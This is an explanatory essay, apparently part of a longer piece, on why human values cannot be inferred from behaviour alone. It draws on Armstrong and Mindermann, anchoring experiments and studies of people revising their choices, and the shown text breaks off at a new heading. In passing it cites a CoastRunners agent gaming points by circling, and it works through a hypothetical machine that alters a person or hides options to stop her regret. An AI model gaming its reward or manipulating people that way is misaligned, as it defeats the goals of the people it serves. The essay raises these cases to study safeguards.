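# Meta-preferences, self-explanations and shared theory of mind as assumptions for learning human values

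## Why can behaviour alone not separate a person's values from their mistakes?

Value learning means inferring what a person values so that a machine can act on it. The usual alternative is to write the machine's goal by hand, but hand-written goals can go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a program that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners because it had found a way to collect more points by crashing round in circles. A machine that inferred what its designers wanted might avoid this, and people's behaviour is the natural place to look for evidence. Since about 2000, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have written algorithms that take a record of someone's behaviour and search for the goal that best explains it.

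Most of these algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. Random slips average out over enough observations, but people also make systematic mistakes, and a learner that allows only for random slips will treat those mistakes as preferences. To correct for this, it would have to know which actions are mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, concluded that a learner cannot work this out from behaviour alone, however much data it has.

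### An irrelevant number and a box of chocolates

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec give a good example of an apparent mistake in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 MBA students at MIT six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates, with brief descriptions but no prices. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their own social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it.

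The sales were for real money. A random device decided whether the yes/no answer or the stated maximum would settle the sale. If it picked the stated maximum, the procedure drew a price at random and sold the product at that price only if the student had offered more. Overstating the maximum risked paying too much and understating it risked missing a bargain, so students did best by stating their true maximum.

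Students whose digits fell in the lowest fifth offered $9.55 on average for the chocolates, while those in the highest fifth offered $20.64. The correlation between digits and offers was .419. Average offers for the keyboard ranged from $16 to $56. Psychologists call this effect of an irrelevant number anchoring. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they seemed to know which product they liked more without knowing how much they liked either.

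Anchoring in general is about as robust as any effect in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average difference between responses to high and low anchors (0.825 standard deviations), even after allowing for publication bias. But it also found signs that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number and when participants have money at stake. Both conditions apply to the chocolate experiment.

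Attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same manipulation on ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, whose abstract reports very weak effects for those goods and none for simple lotteries. In another experiment by Ariely's group, people named a price for listening to unpleasant noise. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they had failed to replicate it, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new results agreed with the old ones.

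The most systematic check is *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019). It varied the source of the number (social security digits or a drawn card), the setting and the cover story, and none of these explained why earlier studies disagreed. Across 30 items pooled from five studies, the average correlation was .27, which is real but well below the original. Chocolates were one of the less reliable items. In the original experiment, the fifth of participants with the highest numbers offered 2.16 times as much for them as the fifth with the lowest, and a Swedish repetition by Bergman and colleagues gave 2.11. The ratio was only 1.26 in Yoon's own first study, with a correlation too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.87 in the study by Fudenberg's group, where people with high numbers offered less. Most of Yoon's students would not have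 paid $25 for chocolates whatever number they saw, so anchors of $40 and $90 were equally out of range, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Some people offer more or less for goods depending on a number that has nothing to do with the goods. Nearly everyone who hears about this calls it a mistake, but what justifies that judgement?

### Planners, rewards and compatible pairs

Suppose one student from that classroom would offer $10 for the chocolates after seeing a low number and $20 after seeing a high one. (The real experiment showed each student only one number, so it measured the effect across the group, not in any individual.) Her policy, written π, is a full description of what she would do in every situation, including what she would offer after seeing numbers she will never see.

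Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy, π, as the result of two hidden things, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the more or less rational process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her cleverness and all her biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is a candidate account of her. It is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted those things and made decisions that way would do exactly what she does.

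At least two pairs of values and planner fit her behaviour. In one, she cares about chocolates and money to a fixed degree, but her planner lets the last number she saw influence her offer. In the other, her planner is flawless, and she likes naming a sum close to the last number she saw. The second account is silly, but it predicts offers of $10 and $20 in the same situations as the first, and auctioning more chocolates to her would not change that.

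The formal argument assumes that the learner knows the person's policy π and the workings of the environment perfectly. The learner can therefore already predict everything she will do, and observing her further would add nothing. Any remaining ambiguity between her values and her mistakes is not due to a lack of data about her behaviour.

Armstrong had made the point informally with a toy agent in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The agent presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and another press of X switches it back. That is its entire program, but knowing it still leaves at least three interpretations open. The agent may want button 0 pressed, and X overrides that desire, like coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, and X frees it from some constraint, like a release from tiresome social duties.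 Or it may be rational throughout, and X changes what it enjoys.

### Any reward function will do

The first theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann generalises this. For any policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. So the student may love chocolates, loathe them, or care only about the number of pigeons in Boston, and in each case some way of deciding would lead from that preference to her actual offers. Her behaviour constrains the planner almost as little, since it rules out only planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

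One might hope that a cautious machine could live with the uncertainty by choosing actions that turn out tolerably under every candidate. A theorem that the paper takes over from Tom Everitt and colleagues rules this out. The regret of a policy under R is the gap between the best return that any policy could have earned under R and the return that this policy earns. Writing μ for the machine's own policy, the theorem says that for every μ

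max over R of Reg(μ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over μ′ and R of Reg(μ′, R)).

Whatever the machine does, its conduct is at least half as bad under some reward function as the worst conduct possible under any reward function. A person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function, because it rules out none.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every score in R, or adding a constant to all of them, changes neither the best actions nor the order of preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. Some reward functions imply the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, and a learner can narrow these down by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments do not resolve the ambiguity between wants and errors, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is, and π already contains her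 behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be. Here the description is the policy, and the "ought" is the reward function that a helpful machine should serve.

### Why simplicity does not rescue the learner

The paper's surprising result is that planners that ignore their input are simple, so Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not rule them out. No-free-lunch theorems like this one usually alarm nobody. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, for example, and scientists cope by preferring the simple ones. It is natural to try the same approach here, since a planner that ignores its input looks contrived.

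Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function from the policy itself. They call such pairs degenerate because they fit the behaviour trivially and give no sensible account of values.

The indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), combines the planner that always outputs π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the student wants nothing and just makes these offers.

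The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Under this pair, she always wants to do what she is doing, so offering $20 after a high number fully achieves what she wants.

The anti-greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π), reverses both the planner and the reward function. A negated planner, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), treats the reward function as if every score had the opposite sign. Under this pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the action she hates most. The two reversals cancel, so the offers are the same.

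The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Given the simplest compatible pair, a short program can produce π by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. Another short program can turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, for instance by combining a planner that outputs π for every reward function with a reward function that is always zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

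The same reasoning covers a more worrying case. If (p, R) is compatible with a person's behaviour, so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R). The two pairs are about equally complex, since they differ by only two minus signs. Even if a learner found the sensible account, in which the student likes chocolate and anchors sway her, an account in which she dislikes chocolate but plans as if she liked it would fit her behaviour just as well. A machine that acted on the second account would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

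The result depends on the programming language. It would fail in one rigged so that the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where steps like applying a planner or flipping a sign need only short programs. Nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable in general, but it is hard to see how an ordinary language would fail such a modest test.

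Other measures of simplicity do not do much better. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent pair, since that pair runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be of similar complexity excludes all three pairs, but still allows a hybrid that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

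### The part without a proof

So far the paper has shown that the degenerate pairs lie close to the minimum of complexity. A learner that favours simplicity might still choose the sensible pair if that pair were the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is markedly more complex, but they do not prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

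They give three reasons for believing it. First, a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about error. Besides including the fact that anchoring exists, it must specify how far each number shifts each offer, and why chocolates and wine differ, for an individual in every situation. Second, human judgement varies. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently, people within one culture disagree about which choices are rational in a famous puzzle about gambles (the Allais paradox), and some of them change their minds when they hear an argument. A verdict about someone's errors therefore reflects the judge as well as the person judged. Third, people have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for a very long time and have not found one. Economists' "revealed preference" comes closest, but it assumes that people choose rationally.

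A published reply to the paper criticised this gap. The critic suggested that the simplest way to generate the student's policy may be to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function, since her behaviour comes from a brain that wants some things and pursues them imperfectly. Any short description of π would then already contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which are built out of π, would all be slightly longer. The theorems don't rule this out. The three reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, which is complex too. The critic added that the argument, if it worked, would also work against physics. Any split of the world's history into laws and initial conditions has degenerate rivals, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

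Armstrong argued that the sensible pair lets one calculate, for every situation, how far the student's action falls short of her own reward, such as how many dollars too high it is after 88 or too low after 07. This table of shortfalls is the bias function. It is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and −1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. Because the sensible pair yields both the policy and an intricate bias function, it must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Either some simple procedure derives the bias function from the policy, or the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the policy. Armstrong granted that such a procedure might exist, but he counted the failure to find one as evidence against it, because it would have to be simple.

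The critic thought that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, and strictly speaking it does, because if the sensible pair is the shortest route to the policy, then specifying the bias function takes almost no extra information. The critic did not believe the hypothesis, but thought the paper had failed to rule it out. Neither side could settle the matter, and the conjecture remains plausible but unproved.

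Armstrong also pointed to the reversed pair, and here his case seems to me stronger than the critic's, though it does not show that simplicity is useless everywhere. The critic objected that any theory has a twin with two cancelling minus signs, and that this does not trouble scientists. That is true, but a physicist who adopts such a twin still predicts the same eclipses, whereas a machine that adopts the reversed pair predicts the same offers and then pursues the opposite goal. The twin may be a few symbols longer, but this does not help much. A learner that halves its confidence for each additional bit would still give the twin a non-negligible share of its belief, and the theorem does not establish which of the two is longer.

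Banning the reversed pair and the three degenerate ones would not solve the problem. Armstrong observed that two bits of information would rule out the degenerate pairs. Others almost as bad would then take their place, and anyone who kept adding exclusions until only the sensible pair was left would have specified that pair by hand.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases with very few assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents that moved about a grid with built-in flaws such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the reversed reward, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the agent's reward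 in some of the tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was much less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the gain. They concluded that learners would need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

### What an assumption has to supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption: an assumption, not derivable from observed behaviour, that favours some compatible pairs over others. A little probability theory shows where it has to go. Before seeing anything, the learner gives each pair a prior probability P(p, R). When it learns the policy, it strikes out every pair with p(R) ≠ π and scales up the rest. Two compatible pairs therefore stand in the same ratio afterwards as before:

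P(p₁, R₁ | π) / P(p₂, R₂ | π) = P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂).

If "she likes chocolate and anchors sway her" and "she likes matching numbers" start out equally probable, they remain so after we observe her behaviour, because both predict it equally well. Only a different prior can separate them or, equivalently, an extra update that reweights the pairs of values and mistakes that fit her behaviour. "Treat the influence of irrelevant numbers as error" is an update of this kind.

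That update does not follow from the evidence alone. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is likelier under the first, but every compatible pair gives the same probability to everything the student could do or say. If she announces afterwards that the number misled her, her statement is as likely under the indifferent pair as under the sensible one. It bears on her values only because of a rule that such statements count, and that rule did not come from watching her.

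The normative assumption is therefore part of the definition of the student's reward. Two learners with different normative assumptions can make all the same predictions about her and still act differently on her behalf, because they define "what she wants" differently. Better predictions will not show which definition is right. Brain scans would give the learners more data, but they would still need a rule for which internal quantity counts as wanting. One can criticise a normative assumption only as one would a definition, by asking whether people could accept its conclusions and whether those conclusions are consistent with each other.

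People nevertheless separate values from mistakes all the time. Those who hear about the chocolate experiment usually agree that it shows a mistake, without considering whether the students enjoy matching numbers. The theorem also applies to human observers, who have only behaviour to go on. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree on such judgements must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. If so, a machine might be able to use the assumptions people already have.

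Armstrong and others have proposed three sources for the assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. People judge their own decisions, so a learner could treat what they regret, or wish they were less prone to, as error. They also explain their actions, and a learner could assume that those explanations are mostly true accounts of their motives. Finally, people use largely the same method, their theory of mind, to infer each other's beliefs, desires and mistakes. A learner could copy that method, even though it could never have derived the method from behaviour alone.

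## Can people's judgements of their own mistakes show what they value?

People often feel and express regret when they get something they did not want. In a blog post called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong proposed that a learner could assume that these feelings and expressions carry true information about a person's reward function. (Regret here means the everyday feeling, not the gap in returns that computer scientists call regret.) People already make this assumption about each other. When a friend complains about a sofa she bought, we conclude that she wanted a different sofa rather than that she enjoys complaining.

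### The sword and the iPhone

In Armstrong's example, someone has an even chance of being given a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy with the gift if it is a sword and unhappy if it is an iPhone.

It seems obvious that she wants the sword, but her behaviour does not show it. She did not choose the gift, and speaking is an action like any other, which she might perform for its own sake. Armstrong gives her four weights, any of which can be negative:

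- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much more she likes saying "happy" than "unhappy", whatever she received.
- γ is an extra liking for saying "happy" that applies only after a sword.
- δ is an extra liking for saying "happy" that applies only after an iPhone.

He considers two planners. The rational planner, p, picks the remark with the higher reward, and the anti-rational planner, −p, picks the remark with the lower one.

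After a sword, "happy" earns her β + γ more than "unhappy". A rational person says it only if β + γ ≥ 0, which means γ ≥ −β. After an iPhone the difference is β + δ, and she says "unhappy" only if β + δ ≤ 0, which means δ ≤ −β. So the rational planner fits her behaviour when

γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

The anti-rational planner reverses both inequalities and fits when

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

α does not appear in either condition. The remark comes after the gift and cannot change it, so her preference between the gifts does not affect what she does.

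Suppose that β = 1, γ = 2 and δ = −3, and that she is rational. After a sword, "happy" is worth 1 + 2 = 3 more than "unhappy", so she says "happy". After an iPhone, it is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so she says "unhappy". She would say the same things whether α was 5 or −5. Now suppose instead that β = −1, γ = −2 and δ = 3, and that she is anti-rational. After a sword, "happy" is worth 3 less than "unhappy", so she says "happy". After an iPhone, it is worth 2 more, so she says "unhappy". Her words are the same as before, and α could still take any value.

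Under the regret assumption, α ≥ 0, because she complained about the iPhone and not about the sword. But her complaints still fit both planners. With α = 5, the rational woman wants the sword and says so honestly. The anti-rational woman also wants the sword, but she would like to lie by complaining about it when she gets it and praising the iPhone when she doesn't. Each time she tries to lie, she tells the truth instead, so her reports match the rational woman's.

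A machine choosing her next present would give her a sword whether it took her to be rational or anti-rational. The difference matters when the machine learns from actions she never comments on, because she tends to pursue what she wants if she is rational and the opposite if she is anti-rational.

### What her attempts to get the sword add

Armstrong then lets her influence the draw. Suppose one lever raises the chance of a sword from 50 to 80 percent and another lowers it to 20 percent. With α = 5, the first lever adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to her expected reward from the gift, and the second subtracts 1.5. As long as she cares more about the gift than about the remark that follows, she will pull the first lever if she is rational and the second if she is anti-rational.

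This would settle the question if there were only two possible planners. But she now makes two kinds of decision, and she might be good at one and bad at the other, so there are four possible planners. Each has to explain the same honest remarks from someone who wants the sword.

| How she pursues gifts | How she chooses remarks | Lever she pulls | What she wants to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally | Rationally | 80 percent | The truth |
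| Rationally | Anti-rationally | 80 percent | A lie |
| Anti-rationally | Rationally | 20 percent | The truth |
| Anti-rationally | Anti-rationally | 20 percent | A lie |

If she pulls the 80 percent lever, the planners in the first two rows remain possible. The mixed planner describes a woman who is good at getting swords but very bad at lying about them.

Simplicity can now help a learner choose between planners, because the fully rational planner needs one rule for everything she does, while the mixed planner needs two rules and a description of where each applies. Before the regret assumption, simplicity could not separate the sensible account from its reverse, because the two differed only by a pair of minus signs. The assumption fixes the sign of her preference for the sword, so the learner can no longer reverse the planner and the preference together. Repeating the experiment with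 other gifts and other ways of getting them strengthens the case for the rational planner. If her actions keep matching her words, one rule covers every new trial, whereas a planner that is only sometimes competent needs a longer description each time.

Armstrong concludes that she is most likely rational, but he compares only planners that respond to her reward in some way. He does not rule out the indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever she wants and may still be the simplest. This matters little in the sword case, because the regret assumption fixes α directly. But under the indifferent planner, her actions give no information about preferences she has not put into words.

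### Savage's second thoughts

Unlike the woman in the example, who never changes her mind about which gift she regrets, the statistician Leonard Savage revised his choices. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, to choose between some hypothetical gambles. Savage's answers broke one of his own principles. He reconsidered, changed his answers, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error".

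This version of the problem uses invented prizes and a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, the safe option pays $10 on every ticket. The risky option pays $14 on tickets 1 to 20, nothing on tickets 21 to 25, and $10 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, those 75 tickets should not affect the decision, because in each choice they pay the same under both options. A person who follows the principle should therefore choose the same option both times.

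Many people choose the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Allais thought this reasonable, since the safer option guarantees a win in the first choice but gives only a one-in-four chance of winning in the second. A learner that relies on people's own verdicts needs evidence of whether those people would agree with Allais or with Savage.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed each person an argument for the opposite choice, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

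Economists later repeated the test with 147 people who stood to receive real money. Before reading any argument, 60 of them broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did, although 65 people had switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 respected it after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 who had respected it broke it after reading Allais's. Obedience to the experimenter does not seem to explain the switching, because in a related experiment people who read only the argument against their own choices were about as likely to switch as people who read both arguments. Many of these people apparently had no settled view about whether their choice was a mistake.

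They did not change their minds at random, however. Some people violated the principle in the way Allais defended, and others did the reverse, taking the risk first and playing safe second, which nobody has given a good reason for doing. At the start, violations were split fairly evenly between the two patterns. At the end, 50 people showed the pattern Allais defended and only 11 showed the reverse. People seem willing to call a choice a mistake when no one can defend it, and a learner could rely on those judgements more than on the rest.

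### Rules that people chose and then broke

Slovic and Tversky argued with people about particular choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead asked people which general rules they wanted to follow, then showed them where they had broken those rules.

Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. In the first part, participants saw six standard rules of rational choice shown as pictures, with coloured circles in place of lotteries. For each rule, they could either let it make a decision for them or make the decision themselves, and their answer could affect what they earned. To test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them, the experiment also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A".

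About 85 percent of participants accepted each standard rule, and about 10 percent accepted its opposite. In the second part, everyone chose between real lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants often broke the rules on them. People who had accepted a rule were not better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

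In the third part, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had picked. They could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left 37 percent as they were. The rest were mixed cases. When participants resolved a conflict one way or the other, they sided with the rule 79 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the opposite rules.

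These averages hide large differences between the rules. The last column of the table below shows the share of conflicts in which people changed their lotteries to fit the opposite rule, with the number of such conflicts in brackets.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries | Dropped rule | Left as it was | Changed to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% (7) |
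| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you did not pick changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% (42) |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% (22) |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% (8) |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% (29) |
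| Dominance: take the lottery that is likelier to beat any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% (16) |

Participants corrected only about a third of their violations of independence, the rule closest to Savage's principle. They left almost half of their violations of dominance uncorrected, even though it was the rule that most participants had accepted.

Fatigue may explain some of this. People left 31 percent of conflicts alone the first time they met one for a given rule and 40 percent the last time, though that rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay a dollar to keep a decision for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. The share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33 to 65 percent in that version.

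Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as a better guide to what people want, because people know more when they revise than when they first choose. This is sensible, but a revision is also behaviour, so preferring the revised choice to the first is another normative assumption.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data, reproduced the original totals and found no coding errors. But they objected that the original analysis had treated several decisions by one person as independent and had given more weight to rules with more lottery questions. After correcting for this and testing each rule separately, they found that people reliably favoured a rule over its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The results for consistency and branch independence are weak evidence either way, because people had broken the opposite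 rules only seven and eight times. Independence and dominance had more cases to compare, and those cases give little support to the view that people see their violations as errors.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 Americans, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The original results held up, although the effects were smaller. The researchers suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but may not recognise violations of complicated ones, even when someone points them out.

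Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment fits this suggestion. They tested the independence rule on 500 people, who changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31 percent. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 against 17 percent), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation. Still, some people may revise a choice because they defer to a rule, not because they have thought it over and decided the choice was wrong.

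Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also collected people's preferences over rules and gambles and let them revise any that conflicted. According to a later working paper with the same title (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to find out whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

A learner could reasonably give more weight to people's judgements about simple rules. The rule "An irrelevant number should not change what I offer" is about as simple as the rule about irrelevant alternatives, so people might well correct anchored offers if someone showed them the effect, though Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test this.

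### Mistakes people do not notice

Regret can correct only the errors that people notice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. They add that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which would be odd if people intuitively understood their own errors well. They also cite a 1983 study in which people's statements about their own values shifted with the order of the questions. For reasons like these, they reject the idea that a learner could just adopt each person's assessment of their own rationality.

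In the anchoring experiment, a student who offers $20 for chocolates after seeing a high number may have no idea that the number affected her. If so, she won't regret her offer, and a learner that relies on regret to identify mistakes will record $20 as her true valuation. Treating a lack of regret as evidence that no mistake occurred is therefore unsafe, because the learner would preserve errors that people never detect.

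Splitting the question in two may help. Experimenters can establish whether irrelevant numbers affect offers, and the student can then say whether she wants them to affect hers. She can answer without detecting the bias in herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck's third stage worked in much the same way, since participants did not have to find their own inconsistencies.

But Nielsen and Rehbeck could show each person two of her own choices that clashed, whereas the chocolate experiment had only one number per student. A student could accept that anchors influence people in general, agree that this is bad, and still insist that her own $20 offer reflected what the chocolate was worth to her. Because of this blind spot, her judgement would not help the learner correct her offer.

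### Who is listening

People also fake or hide regret. Armstrong asks whether the woman with the gift is speaking in private, speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given it to her, or talking about a different present. The answers affect how much her words reveal about her preferences.

This could undermine the argument from simplicity, which favoured the rational planner on the assumption that her expressions of regret were always correct. If they are reliable only in some settings, the learner needs a description of those settings, which will be long. Without it, the learner must again guess which parts of her behaviour are noise or bias and which express her values.

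Armstrong thinks that even the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct can help somewhat in inferring people's values when combined with an assumption of simplicity. A learner could also ask people about regret, for instance whether someone who complains in a given situation is likely to mean it. If it assumes that the answers are right, it can work out in more detail when stated regret is genuine. It might also look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

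Answers to questions about regret can also be wrong or insincere, so this approach still requires trust, but at another level. It may help even so, because the woman has a motive to flatter the relative who gave her the iPhone, while a stranger who hears about the scene does not. One question about a type of situation can also cover many separate complaints.

A reader of *Normative assumptions* raised the case of someone who regrets every choice she makes. Suppose she says "unhappy" after either gift. Her complaint about the sword implies α ≤ 0 and her complaint about the iPhone implies α ≥ 0, so the learner has to infer that α = 0, meaning she does not care which she gets. But she may care a great deal and be unable to enjoy either. The learner would need evidence other than her regret.

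### When a machine tries to prevent regret

Armstrong also warned that a learner which relied on regret alone might become a "regret-minimiser". Regret is supposed to be evidence about what a person wants. A machine that treated the absence of regret as the goal could give the woman an iPhone and conceal that a sword had been available, or it could change her until she stopped complaining about anything.

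A natural safeguard is to infer her reward function from what she regretted before the machine intervened, and to judge the machine by that function afterwards. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, under which a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores badly by that function. Manipulative advertising is a mild example and coercive brain surgery an extreme one. A woman altered to welcome any gift might turn down chances to get a sword, which would score badly by her original reward function.

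The safeguard weakens if the machine is unsure what she wants. Let R be the reward function it thinks she has. Let R′ be a rival that agrees with R as long as the machine leaves her alone, but counts whatever she does after the alteration as what she really wants. If the machine gives R′ a small probability ε, the value it expects from altering her is

ε × (value by R′) + (1 − ε) × (value by R).

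Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 under both R and R′. Altering her is worth 6 under R but 500 under R′, because the machine can choose an alteration that makes her extremely easy to satisfy. If ε is 1 percent, the expected value of altering her is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94. The machine would alter her even though it was 99 percent confident that this would make her worse off.

The regret assumption alone does not prevent this. A woman altered to want iPhones would say she was happy with her iPhone, and a learner that accepted every such statement would count hers as evidence for R′. The learner also needs an assumption about which statements count, and that assumption must exclude statements the machine caused.

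### Biases as sensible shortcuts

Some cognitive scientists think it is too harsh to call anchoring an error, as the discussion so far has done. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) calls a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best possible use of a person's limited time and brainpower. On his account, many well-known biases, including anchoring, are consistent with this standard. A person estimating a quantity might start from a number she already has in mind and adjust it step by step. Each step takes effort, so at some point it makes sense to stop, even though her estimate is still too close to where she began.

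If this is right, a learner could use it as a theory of the planner. The learner would assume that people put about as much thought into a problem as it deserves, and would allow for the errors that remain. This could be much more accurate than assuming that people choose perfectly apart from random slips.

Armstrong and Mindermann gave two reasons to doubt this approach. First, it might be possible to show that many biases were optimal in some ancestral environment, but doing so in practice looks extremely difficult. Second, the approach assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they consider plainly false. The second objection is strongest against accounts that derive people's goals from natural selection. It would largely not apply to a theory that took the goals from elsewhere and used people's limited resources only to explain how they pursue them.

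People can also make mistakes by the standard of resource-rationality. Lieder estimated that human decision-making was on average at most 88 percent as resource-rational as it could be. A system learning people's values would still have to separate these mistakes from what people value.

A sensible shortcut can still produce a result that doesn't reflect what a person values. Suppose the student was right not to spend ten minutes working out what the chocolates were worth to her. Her offer of $20 may still be more than she would have named after those ten minutes, and a machine that could do the thinking for her without using her time would have no reason to copy it. Calling the shortcut rational changes our assessment of her planner but doesn't change her reward function. It does make her regret harder to interpret. If she later wishes she had offered less, she may regret the price but still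 approve of having decided quickly, and a learner would need to know whether she regrets the quick decision or only the price.

### Whether there is anything underneath the errors

Economists use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They usually assume that the purified preferences will obey the standard rules of rational choice. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attacked this assumption in a 2016 paper. Purification treats a person as if she had a coherent chooser inside her and her psychology distorted its decisions before she acted. Infante and his colleagues call this chooser the "inner rational agent" and deny that there is one behind people's mistakes.

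Their objection applies to the chocolates. Calling $20 a mistake seems to imply that some other price was right. But nobody can make an offer without some number or context in mind, and removing one influence leaves others in place. The student, like the others in her classroom, may have a stable order of preference but no stable price. If so, a reward function that gives the chocolates an exact dollar value would describe a value she never had.

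This objection is less of a problem for Armstrong's approach than for the economists', because he uses regret to help define the reward function, not to uncover a hidden one, and a definition doesn't require an inner agent. Another reader of his post remarked that this assumes there are no independent moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts could keep the same procedure and treat regret as evidence about them.

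This approach needs reasonably consistent judgements, which the experiments show people give on only some questions. Most people would probably agree that social security digits should not set the price of chocolates, but they may have no comparable view about what the price should be. A learner would represent the student more faithfully by recording a range than by inventing an exact figure. If she has never judged between $10 and $20, a machine bidding for her has no grounds for calling either her true price, but it does have grounds for ignoring the digits when it chooses between them.

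## Do people's explanations of their actions give their real reasons?

Regret is only a small part of what people say about their values. A student who offers $20 for a box of chocolates may never regret it, but if someone asks why she offered so much, she will have an answer, perhaps that she loves Belgian chocolate or wanted a present for her mother. After proposing that a learner trust expressions of regret, Armstrong asked why it should stop there when we could also ask people what they value.

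### Statements, and statements about statements

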